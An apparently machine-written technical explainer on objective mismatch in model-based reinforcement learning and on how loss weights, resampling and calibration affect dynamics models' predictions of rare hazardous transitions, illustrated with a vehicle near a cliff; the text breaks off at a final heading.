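# Reweighting rare or decision-critical transitions when training dynamics models

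## Dynamics models, and why accurate prediction need not mean good control

A dynamics model is trained to predict what happens next when an agent takes a given action. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to try out actions in simulation, which reduces the need for costly or dangerous trial and error in the real world. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act from rewards, and researchers call it model-based when the agent uses a dynamics model in this way.

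A vehicle drives across a plateau with a cliff along one side. Its *state* $s$ is its position, heading and speed, and its *action* $a$ is a steering and braking command. A *transition* is one step, made up of a state, an action and the next state $s'$. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ scores each step, here with a small penalty for time and a penalty of 100 for going over the edge. A *policy* $\pi$ is a fixed rule that picks an action in each state. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected total future reward from state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 at each step. Instead of following a fixed rule, a *planner* runs many candidate action sequences through the dynamics model at every step, adds up the predicted rewards, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. When a dynamics model works on images or learned representations, people usually call it a *world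 model*.

Suppose the planner must choose between a track along the cliff edge and a detour inland. The track saves time worth 2 points. If the chance of a fall on the track is $p$, the track beats the detour by $2 - 100p$, so it is better only when $p$ is below 2%. If the real chance is 5%, the planner should take the detour. It will wrongly choose the track if the model predicts 1%, but it will choose correctly if the model predicts 30%, even though that prediction is much less accurate. Ordinary training measures the size of a prediction error but not its effect on the decision.

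### What training minimizes

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the two standard losses. A model $f_\theta$ that outputs a single predicted state minimizes squared error. A model $p_\theta$ that outputs a probability distribution maximizes log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Over $N$ logged transitions:

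$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert s'_i - f_\theta(s_i,a_i)\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \max_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i)$$

Both are plain averages over the data. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 logged steps the vehicle goes over the edge and drops one metre, but the model predicts level ground. The squared error on that step is 1. On the other 999 steps the model is off by 10 centimetres, a squared error of 0.01, so the average loss is about 0.011. Predicting the fall perfectly would lower the loss by 0.001, about as much as improving every other prediction by half a centimetre.

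Log-likelihood behaves similarly. If the model gave the fall a probability of 0.01 and training raised that to 0.9, the average log-likelihood would rise by 0.0045. Raising the probability of every ordinary outcome from 0.900 to 0.904 would have about the same effect. The squared-error figures, however, depend on units. Rarity divides a transition's contribution to the average by 1,000, but a large enough error can offset this. For example, missing a ten-metre drop in a single step would give a squared error of 100, which would dominate the average.

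There is a respectable argument for training on accuracy anyway. The simulation lemma, which Luo and colleagues trace to Kearns and Singh, bounds the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality. If the model's next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon$ in total, in every state and for every action, and the reward function is known, then

$$\lvert V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{real}} \rvert \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

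where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. A perfect model gives perfect evaluations. The guarantee weakens quickly after that: with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows a gap of 49.5, when the most any policy could earn is 100. Also, $\epsilon$ is a worst case over all states, the cliff edge included, and training lowers an average.

Later versions of the lemma do use the average error on logged data, but they add a term that grows as the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, see two difficulties with relying on this bound: a model of limited capacity may never reach zero error in a complex environment, even with endless data, and keeping the new policy close to the old one makes it harder to improve on the old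 one quickly. If the logs come from cautious drivers who stayed inland, for example, the bound is looser for a policy that takes the cliff track.

### Objective mismatch

*Objective mismatch* is the gap between the prediction loss a model is trained on and the control performance it is used for. The term comes from *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020), which describes two separate optimization problems. Training picks the parameters $\theta$ that maximize likelihood, while control picks the actions that maximize reward. The reward does not appear in the training problem.

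To see how much this matters, they used PETS, an algorithm that trains probabilistic networks and plans by sampling action sequences and refining the best ones. They ran it on simulations of cartpole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. For each of 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models, they plotted log-likelihood against the reward the planner earned, averaged over ten trials. They measured log-likelihood on expert runs, on runs by PETS itself ("on-policy" data), and on points spread over the whole space of states and actions.

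| Data used to measure likelihood | Correlation with reward, cartpole | Correlation with reward, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole state-action space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

More accurate models give better control in most of these cases, but the correlation is weak. On cartpole it disappears when accuracy is averaged over the whole space, most of which is irrelevant to balancing the pole. The method of averaging also matters. When Lambert and colleagues scored half-cheetah models on unbroken stretches of trajectory instead of small shuffled batches, the correlation rose from just under 0.5 to 0.63, though larger batches alone accounted for part of the gain.

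They next trained cartpole models and reran the controller after every epoch (one pass through the data). For probabilistic networks trained on the whole-space data, reward peaked well before validation loss (the loss on data held back from training) reached its minimum. Reward had passed its peak by epoch 500, while validation loss was still falling slowly. The models' error on on-policy data began to rise before the reward fell, so a validation set drawn from the states the controller visits would have given some warning.

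Lambert and colleagues started with a trained cartpole model that achieved a reward of 176, close to the task's maximum of 180. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, with a heavy penalty for any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the plans from the original and altered models looked alike except for a peak at one time step.

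This proves that a model can have high likelihood and control badly. It does not show that ordinary training often produces such models, because this one was found by using an optimizer to search for it. The study covers only two simulated tasks and one planning algorithm, and the epoch and altered-model experiments use only cartpole. It includes no hazards such as collisions and does not score predictions of rare transitions separately. It therefore establishes that average likelihood is an unreliable guide to reward, but not how much of that unreliability comes from rare events. As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues tried a loss weight that shrinks with distance from a known good trajectory.

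Newer architectures show the same pattern. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, fine-tuned a JEPA world model, which predicts a learned embedding of the next image instead of the image itself. On a block-pushing task, the first epoch cut one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Error kept falling over the next four epochs, but success stayed flat. Across fifteen checkpoints from the end of the first epoch onward, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

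Success could also level off because the task is already nearly solved, so Cheung and He looked separately at the parts of the workspace with the least training data. Success there started at 80%, which left room to improve, but it also stopped improving after the first epoch. They then resampled the training data to favour rare block positions, which raised the share from sparse regions from 27% to 44%, and found no detectable gain in planning there. Their evaluation uses 50 test trajectories and cannot detect differences below roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit.

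In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a world model of a simulated lunar lander on human flights that included crashes. In one run, the planner's return peaked around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while validation loss kept improving. Other runs with the same data and settings did not collapse, and none of the 108 summary statistics they screened, all computed without flying the lander, reliably predicted which runs would collapse. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports that training language-model agents on deliberately mismatched observations made their predictions much worse but still preserved substantial task gains.

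Planning adds to the problem because a planner compares hundreds of candidate sequences and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, which favours sequences whose outcomes the model overestimates. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, point out that better average accuracy therefore does not prevent catastrophic failures at the points the optimizer chooses. If the vehicle's model places the edge correctly along 99% of the cliff, the planner may well choose a route along the remaining 1%, where a misplaced edge can make a shortcut look safe.

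### The older idea in control engineering

Control engineers reached a similar conclusion around 1990. Before then, as Gevers (2005) recounts in *Identification for Control*, they had long fitted the best model they could and then designed a controller as if the model were the true system. An exact model is optimal for every purpose, but an approximate one can only be good or bad for a particular use.

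Gevers illustrates this with a system that engineers write as $1/(s+1)$ and a model of it, $1/s$, where $s$ is a frequency variable, not a state. Under a constant input of 1, the real system settles at 1 while the model's output grows forever, so the model is a very poor general description. With a feedback controller of gain $K$ set to hold the output at 1, the real system settles at $K/(K+1)$ and the model predicts 1. The model is therefore far off at $K=1$, where the real system settles at 0.5, but good enough at $K=100$, where it settles at 0.99.

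Engineers design the controller from the model, so the controller does not exist yet when they fit the model. The field addressed this with *identification for control*, in which engineers repeatedly fit a model, design a controller, and collect new data with that controller running. Industry took up these schemes quickly, although they do not in general converge to the best achievable controller. The choice of data alone can make a large difference. Gevers describes a simulation that estimated the highest feedback gain that would keep a system stable, where the true limit was 2.2. The estimate averaged 1.36 with data collected without feedback and 2.04 with data collected under feedback.

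The question arose again in reinforcement learning, in work on *misspecified* model classes, which are sets of candidate models that do not contain the true dynamics. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives guarantees for this case if some model in the class reaches low training error and the learner has a good exploration distribution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes*, Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013) argue that even with unlimited data, the model with the least prediction error need not lead to the best policy.

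In one test by Joseph and colleagues, a simulated car has to climb out of a valley past something close to a hazard, a rock on the slope that slows the car by a fixed amount the model class cannot represent. With a slight rock, the policy from the maximum-likelihood model needed about 180 steps, against about 120 with the true dynamics. With a rock twice as strong, the car never reached the goal within 500 steps. Those figures are for a version that used hand-cleaned data; without the cleaning, maximum likelihood failed even with no rock. They then searched the same model class for the model whose policy had the highest estimated reward, and the car got out in about 115 steps despite the stronger rock. The class therefore contained a useful model that maximum likelihood had not selected. They repeated the comparison on a real plate balanced in flowing water. From 45 minutes of data, their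 method kept the plate upright for the full ten seconds in all ten trials, while the maximum-likelihood model kept it upright for less than a second on average.

Wei and colleagues later gathered 46 papers that propose remedies and sorted them into four groups:

- *Distribution correction* adjusts for training data that come from the wrong model or an outdated policy.
- *Control-as-inference* derives the objectives of model and policy from one shared probabilistic problem.
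- *Value-equivalence*, the largest group, asks only that the model yield the same value estimates as the real environment. Value-aware losses belong here.
- *Differentiable planning* builds the planner so that model and policy can train on the same objective.

Wei and colleagues also note an opposing view that, in Bayesian theory, learning from one-step transitions is optimal if the agent tracks its full uncertainty about the dynamics and plans with it. Doing so is generally intractable, so the gap between accurate prediction and good control remains a problem in practice.

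### Rare, hard to predict, decision-critical

The word "important" often conflates three properties of transitions. A transition is rare if it seldom occurs in the logs, difficult if substantial prediction error remains after reasonable training, and *decision-critical* if mispredicting it would change which action the agent chooses. The vehicle on the plateau can encounter a transition with any one of these properties but not the other two.

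Once per trip, the vehicle crosses a steel drain cover and jolts slightly, the same way every time. That transition is rare, but the model can learn it from a few examples, and no choice of route depends on it. Loose gravel in the middle of the plateau makes the wheels slip a few centimetres left or right, at random, at almost every step. The slip is common and its direction can't be predicted even with more training, but fifty metres from the edge it never changes the best action. The vehicle brakes on dry rock beside the cliff every day, and the physics is regular. But if the model predicted a stopping distance of three metres when the true distance was five, the planner would brake too late.

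A fall from the cliff is rare and decision-critical but not especially hard to predict, because gravity acts consistently and the model mostly lacks examples. If the edge crumbles, the fall also becomes hard to predict. The best possible model can then give only a probability, and the choice of route depends on whether that probability is above or below 2%. This threshold depends on the task, not the transition. If the penalty were 10 instead of 100, the threshold would be 20%, and confusing a 5% risk with a 1% risk would no longer change the route.

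Training weights can be based on any of these properties, and the choice determines which transitions are emphasized. Weighting by rarity gives more weight to the drain cover as well as the fall. Weighting by prediction error can put most of the weight on the gravel. Weighting by value can pick out the braking, but only if the value function already assigns a very low value to a fall.

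## What a weight changes in the learned model

A weighted loss multiplies each transition's error by a number before averaging. With log-likelihood, training then minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on transition $i$. Rarity, difficulty or value may be the reason for a large weight, but the effect on the learned model depends mostly on which parts of the transition the weight varies with.

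An *input weight* depends only on the state and action. For example, the vehicle's designers might triple the weight of every step within five metres of the cliff edge, whether or not the vehicle fell. If they tripled the weight of only the steps that ended in a fall, they would be using an *outcome weight*. A *component weight* applies to one part of the prediction, such as the vehicle's height but not its heading, or one region of a predicted image.

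Statisticians make a similar distinction. In *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, Kimura and Hino (2024) separate *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but each input leads to the same outcomes as before, from *target shift*, where the overall frequencies of the outcomes change. An *importance weight* is how often a case occurs under a target distribution divided by how often it occurs in the data. It is an input weight under covariate shift, where the frequencies are those of inputs, and an outcome weight under target shift.

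### The probability that the model learns

Take a single state and action. Let $p(s')$ be the true probability of each next state and $q(s')$ the model's prediction. With plenty of data, this state and action contribute to the loss in proportion to

$$-\sum_{s'} w(s')\,p(s')\log q(s')$$

Let $Z = \sum_{s'} w(s')\,p(s')$, and let $p_w(s') = w(s')\,p(s')/Z$. The values of $p_w$ sum to 1, so $p_w$ is itself a probability distribution, and the expression above equals $Z$ times the ordinary log loss for outcomes drawn from $p_w$. Ordinary log loss is lowest when the prediction matches the distribution behind the outcomes. The minimizer is therefore

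$$q^*(s') = \frac{w(s')\,p(s')}{\sum_{z} w(z)\,p(z)}$$

The learned probability is proportional to the weight times the true probability. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the same formula for continuous outcomes and credits it to Gneiting and Ranjan. The paper is about scoring forecasts, where an outcome-weighted score gives forecasters a reason to misstate their probabilities.

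An input weight has the same value for every $s'$, so it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. It remains only in $Z$, which sets how much this state and action count relative to others. If the model is flexible enough to fit every state-action pair separately, it makes no trade-off between pairs, so the weight does not change the learned model.

An outcome weight does not cancel. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 1% and falls carry a weight of 10, with all other outcomes at 1. The model learns

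$$q^* = \frac{10 \times 0.01}{10 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.092$$

A perfectly trained model with unlimited data would thus predict a 9.2% chance of a fall. The weight multiplies the odds, so true odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99. The model would likewise predict 34% for a true risk of 5%, and 91% for a true risk of 50%.

The weight can change the planner's route. At a true risk of 1%, below the 2% threshold, the planner should take the cliff track. With a weight of 10, it takes the detour, as it would at any true risk above about 0.2%. For this decision, the weight has almost the same effect as raising the penalty for a fall from 100 to 980. A designer who wants that much caution could raise the penalty directly, without changing the model's probabilities.

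The exaggeration builds up over longer plans. If each step carries a 1% risk of a fall, the chance of at least one fall in twenty steps is 18%, but the weighted model predicts 85%.

Reweighting preserves the ranking of risks if every fall has the same weight in every state. The formula then maps a higher true risk to a higher predicted risk, so *discrimination* (how well predictions separate harmful from harmless cases) stays the same while *calibration* (agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) gets worse. If the outcome weight varies from state to state, the ranking can change.

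Models that predict a single next state under squared error shift in the same way. Setting the derivative of the weighted squared error to zero gives

$$f^*(s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,w\,s' \mid s,a\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid s,a\,]}$$

which is a weighted mean. If a fall means a drop of one metre and has a 1% chance, the true mean drop is 1 centimetre. With a weight of 10 on falls, the model predicts 9.2 centimetres. A model that outputs a normal distribution also learns a weighted spread: its standard deviation grows from about 10 centimetres to 29.

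Fixed component weights cancel for the same reason as input weights. Doubling the penalty on height errors does not change the best height prediction, unless the model has too few parameters to fit both height and heading well. But if the designers choose which pixels to upweight by looking at what happened next, such as where a pedestrian appeared, the weights depend on the outcome and distort the prediction at those pixels.

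### Recovering the true probability

If the weights are known, the distortion is easy to reverse: divide each predicted probability by its weight, then rescale so that the results sum to 1. For a hazard with weight $w$ and everything else at weight 1,

$$p = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}$$

With $q = 0.092$ and $w = 10$, the correction gives back the original 1%. It requires a predicted probability, however. A predicted mean drop of 9.2 centimetres could come from a 9.2% chance of falling a metre or from a guaranteed dip of 9.2 centimetres, and a model that outputs only the mean does not distinguish them.

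Researchers on image classification use the same correction. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) applies it as a shift in log-probabilities and states that it requires the uncorrected model to match the distribution it trained on. A weighted dynamics model meets the corresponding condition if it predicts about 9.2% where the formula gives 9.2%. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derive a recovery method from a model of how the algorithm responds to class weights, and validate it on pneumonia detection.

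The alternative is to estimate the correction from held-out data. *Platt scaling* fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve from the model's scores to observed frequencies, and *isotonic regression* fits any curve that never decreases. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested both on ensembles of decision trees. Rebalancing the training data left the F1 score, a common measure of detection, flat or slightly higher, but it made the predicted probabilities less well calibrated, most of all where the imbalance was most extreme. Applying either method once restored calibration to about its original level.

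Platt scaling can fail, though. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, studied models trained after discarding part of the common class. They conclude that Platt scaling may be appropriate if it could have calibrated the same model trained on the full data, but that users should not assume this. Fitting any calibration curve for a dynamics model also requires held-out hazards, and there may be very few of them.

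### When input weights matter

The argument that input weights cancel depends on a flexible model, plentiful data and training to convergence. Real training usually fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

The classic case where weights change the learned model is limited capacity, because the model must make errors somewhere and the weights determine where. Kimura and Hino show that multiplying each example's loss by its importance weight makes the average loss on the training data an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target distribution. If the model class contains the truth, the same predictor is best everywhere, so weights can have no effect, and ordinary maximum likelihood is the best choice as data grow. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, credit Shimodaira with noting this in 2000.

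The simplest possible model outputs the same constant $c$ in every state. If the true change in height is 0 in 99% of cases and 1 in the other 1%, the best $c$ under squared error is the weighted mean of 0 and 1.

| Weight on the rare group | Learned constant | Squared error, rare group | Squared error, common group | Overall squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
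| 10 | 0.092 | 0.82 | 0.0084 | 0.017 |
| 99 (groups count equally) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Equalizing the groups' total weights cuts the rare group's error to about a quarter of its original value but raises overall error 25-fold. Small weights give a better tradeoff because the overall error, $0.0099 + (c-0.01)^2$, rises slowly as $c$ first moves above 0.01. A weight of 2 lowers the rare group's error by 2% and raises overall error by only 1%.

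If the model could use the state to tell the groups apart, for example because the change happens only at the edge, it could predict both exactly at any positive weight. The trade-off arises because the model cannot represent the difference. Real networks can represent it partly, but one that smooths over a sharp cliff edge must get some of the ground or some of the drop wrong. The valley-climbing test of Joseph and colleagues posed the same kind of problem, because their model class could not represent the rock.

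A small dataset makes the result depend on chance, and uneven weights add to this. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted transitions whose average would be as noisy. Take 10,000 transitions, of which 10 are hazards with weight 100. The weights sum to 10,990 and their squares to 109,990, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1,100. At a weight of 1,000 it falls to about 40, and as the weight grows further it approaches 10, the number of hazards. The weights have added no new examples of hazards, and they have made the estimate depend more on the accidents of those ten.

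The same quantity, $n_{\text{eff}}$, appears in a bound that Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) derive in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* for a neural network's error on a target distribution. One term of the bound grows with the mismatch between the target and the training data, and is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$ when the weights are importance weights.

A common remedy is to flatten the weights. In one version, described by Kimura and Hino, each importance weight is raised to a power between 0 and 1, which improves stability but introduces some bias. With a power of one half, the weight of 100 becomes 10, and the effective sample size in the example rises from 1,100 to about 9,300.

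Weights can also change the learned model when training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but could not tell the two rare ones apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had improved on all four by step 70.

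To explain this, they analysed a simplified network with squared loss, where the time needed to learn a distinction can be computed exactly. If the common classes have $R$ times as many examples, distinctions among the rare classes take about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency makes these times about equal, but the network reaches the same end point with or without weights. If the rule held for hazards 1,000 times rarer than ordinary transitions, an unweighted model would take about 32 times as long to learn them. A weight could then considerably improve hazard prediction in a model whose training stops early, even if it would make no difference with unlimited training.

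### Repeating transitions instead of weighting them

Sampling hazardous transitions more often can give the same average loss as multiplying their loss by a weight. Ten copies of a fall add as much to the total as one fall with weight 10, so oversampling by outcome distorts the learned probabilities in the same way and needs the same correction.

Resampling and weighting differ in noise because training uses small random batches. Suppose hazards make up a fraction $f$ of the data and the designer wants them to account for a fraction $a$ of the loss. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares the variance of the gradient, the direction in which each batch moves the parameters. Both methods have the same expected gradient, but the hazards' term in the variance is proportional to $a$ under resampling and to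 $a^2/f$ under weighting, which is larger by a factor of $a/f$.

In the example with 10 hazards among 10,000 transitions and a weight of 100, hazards make up 0.1% of the transitions ($f$) and 9.1% of the total weight ($a$), so that term is 91 times as large. With weighting and batches of 100 transitions, only about one batch in ten contains a hazard, and that hazard counts for about as much as the other 99 transitions together. With oversampling, each batch contains about nine hazards.

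An and colleagues also calculated how large the learning rate can be before training drifts away from the right answer. In a one-parameter problem where two groups should count almost equally, resampling is stable for learning rates up to about 2, whatever the mix in the data. Weighting is stable only up to $4/(1+R)$, where $R$ is the ratio of common to rare examples, so the limit is 0.004 when the ratio is 999 to 1. Resampling had the same advantage in their experiments on regression, classification and off-policy prediction (estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy collected).

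Oversampling gives less noisy gradients than weighting, but it can cause overfitting when there are few rare examples. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on language pairs of very different sizes, such as 56 million sentences for English to Czech and 600,000 for English to Romanian. The variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with weights and 0.62 with oversampling. The models learned faster with oversampling, though both methods reached the same validation loss given enough training. But when Romanian was paired with French, models trained with heavy oversampling overfit Romanian before French had finished improving.

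Li and colleagues' remedy was to oversample strongly at first and return to the natural mix halfway through training. On eight languages, this raised translation scores for the rarest by 3.1 points over the natural mix and lowered scores for the most common by 0.2. For hazards, such a schedule may also undo some of the exaggeration, since the last phase trains on undistorted frequencies. Li and colleagues did not test calibration.

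### Whether weights fade in large networks

In a large network, the weights may end up having no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect had disappeared for most weights.

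The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the models trained with different weights gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models trained with the same weights but different random seeds. Changing the weights therefore made no more difference than changing the seed.

Byrd and Lipton then removed most of the images of one class and used weights to compensate. The weights did not restore the balance, although removing the images had clearly changed the predictions. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, brought back some of the weights' effect. So did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The weights' effect also faded slowly. In a language model usually fine-tuned for three or four epochs, predictions under the more extreme weights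 took more than 100 epochs to settle.

This is consistent with the formula for $q^*$, even though weights on cats and dogs are outcome weights. A picture of a cat is always labeled cat, so the true probability of that label is 1, and the formula then gives 1 at any weight. The outcome weight therefore acts like an input weight, and its effect disappears if a flexible network is trained for long enough.

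Xu and colleagues supply the mathematics for classifiers. When a network can classify every training example correctly, it can always lower the log loss further by becoming more confident, so its parameters keep growing. The loss on an example with margin $m$ (how far the example lies on the right side of the boundary) is then about $e^{-m}$. A weight changes this to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

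which has the same effect as moving the example $\log w$ closer to the boundary. Even for a weight of 256, $\log w$ is only 5.5, and as the margins grow into the hundreds this hardly matters. The boundary approaches the one with the largest possible margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

Xu and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers and gave a version for neural networks with very weak regularization. Larger weights on examples near the decision boundary still help training converge faster. When a linear classifier cannot separate the data, the weights do help determine the final solution.

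Wang and colleagues replied that the problem comes from the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. They replaced the exponential tail with a polynomial one, so the loss falls as $1/m^\alpha$ when the margin $m$ grows. A weight then changes the ratio between margins, and that ratio persists as the model becomes more confident. In their image experiments, this weighted loss beat weighted log loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. Their theory required very strong weights, equal to the cube of the ratio between the class sizes.

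That remedy does not carry over directly to dynamics models trained with squared error to predict positions or velocities, because squared error has no exponential tail. The effect of the weights can still fade during training. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved this for linear models with more parameters than examples. Each training step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights change the multiples, but only one combination of inputs fits every example exactly, so training that reaches zero error arrives at the same model whatever the weights. The result also holds for weights that change during training, as long as each settles at a positive value. Zhai, Dan and colleagues extended it to very wide neural networks.

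Regularization makes the weights matter only if it is strong enough that the network fits its training data noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues showed that if a regularized, weighted network can still bring its training error below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted network by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. They accept that early stopping can help on easy tasks, but they cite benchmarks based on real applications in which weighting methods with early stopping did not significantly beat ordinary training.

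Between very small and very large models, weights still work but may need to be larger than usual. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied retraining only the last layer of a network on $n$ examples with $d$ features. For two normally distributed classes and squared loss, they derived the weight that equalizes the error on both. If the rare class has share $\pi$ and $\delta = d/n$, the weight is

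$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With $\pi = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$, that ratio is 4 and the better weight is 7. The formula requires $\delta < 2\pi$, which means the layer must have fewer features than twice the number of rare examples ($d < 2n\pi$). Otherwise, no weight equalizes the errors. By this standard, a layer trained on ten hazards would need fewer than twenty features. The calculation assumes an idealized problem, but it suggests that model size should be compared with the number of hazards, not the number of transitions.

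### Noisy outcomes and growing data

None of these studies of fading weights trained a dynamics model, and dynamics models differ from image classifiers in ways that affect the argument.

Rare or decision-critical transitions often have noisy outcomes. At a crumbling cliff edge, for example, two nearly identical steps can end differently, one in a fall and one on solid ground. A model that predicts the same risk for both steps cannot fit both outcomes exactly, so an outcome weight will distort that risk as the formula describes. But two logged steps are rarely exactly identical, and a large enough network can memorize them separately, predicting a risk near 100% for one and near 0% for the other. Byrd and Lipton tested something similar by flipping the labels of 5% of their training images. The network fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

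Noise therefore preserves the effect of weights only if something stops the network from memorizing the training data, such as regularization, early stopping or a large number of similar transitions. Engineers want to prevent memorization anyway, because a dynamics model that memorizes chance outcomes predicts new ones badly. Outcome weights probably do affect a model tuned for accuracy on held-out transitions, and distort its predictions.

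Many agents also keep collecting data as they train, storing it in a *replay buffer* from which training draws its batches. Their models may never come close to the end of training, where the results on fading apply. Hazards are a partial exception. If the buffer gains thousands of ordinary transitions but only a few falls, training reuses the same falls many times, and the network may memorize them long before it has fitted the rest. Heavy weights or oversampling would speed up this memorization, as heavy oversampling did with Romanian.

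The closest evidence from a world model is Cheung and He's resampling test, which showed no detectable gain in planning. They selected data by block position, which is part of the state, so their resampling amounts to an input weight. The derivation implies a null result for such a weight when the model is flexible and well trained.

Engineers can check whether an outcome weight is having its full effect by comparing a model's predicted hazard frequency with the observed frequency on held-out transitions. Suppose falls have a weight of 10 and happen on 1% of similar steps. If the model predicts about 9%, the weight is having the full effect described by the formula. If it predicts about 1%, the weight's effect has faded.

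The check matters because correcting for a weight whose effect has faded can make the model dangerously underestimate risk. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 5% risk on the cliff track despite the weight of 10. Dividing out the weight gives 0.5%, which is below the 2% threshold, so the planner sends the vehicle along the edge. A correction fitted to held-out hazards avoids this error because it measures the distortion instead of assuming it from the weight.

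## How to measure hazard fidelity apart from overall accuracy

Engineers add weights to make a model better at predicting hazards, but a weight can improve one aspect of hazard prediction while making another worse.

Average error on ordinary data, such as squared error or log loss, measures *overall accuracy*, but rare hazards barely affect it. To measure hazard prediction, an evaluator can turn predictions into alarms, for example by raising an alarm whenever the predicted chance of a fall exceeds 2%. *Hazard recall* is the share of real hazards that get an alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that get one. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but can't reduce them.

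*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs of one hazard and one harmless case in which the model assigns the higher risk to the hazard, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on a threshold. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC measures only discrimination, so halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave it unchanged but ruin the model's calibration. The *Brier score* reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a hazard, 0 otherwise). *Decision quality* is the real reward that a planner earns when it uses the model.

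Suppose the logs contain 10,000 trips along the cliff track. On 8,000 trips the ground was firm, with a 0.5% risk of a fall, and on 2,000 it was crumbling, with a 5% risk. About 140 trips, or 1.4%, ended in a fall. A flat model predicts a 1.4% risk for every trip, and an accurate model predicts the true risks. A third model, trained with a weight of 10 on falls, predicts 4.8% on firm ground and 34% on crumbling ground. An alarm goes off when the predicted risk reaches 2%, the planner's threshold for taking the detour.

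| Model | Hazard recall | False alarm rate | AUROC | Mean predicted risk | Brier score (lower is better) | Points gained per trip over always taking the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.4% | 0.0138 | 0.6 |
| Accurate | 71% | 19% | 0.76 | 1.4% | 0.0135 | 1.2 |
| Weighted | 100% | 100% | 0.76 | 10.7% | 0.0323 | 0 |

The weighted model has the best recall but produces no gain, because the planner always takes the detour with it. The flat model produces no fall warnings but still yields half of the possible gain. Its Brier score is almost as good as the accurate model's, although the accurate model yields twice the gain.

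Higher recall after reweighting is therefore weak evidence of better hazard prediction. The accurate model would also reach 100% recall if the evaluator lowered its alarm threshold below 0.5%. With a threshold between 5% and 34%, the weighted model would raise the same alarms as the accurate one does at 2%. A fair comparison measures both models' recall at the same false alarm rate.

### When almost every case is harmless

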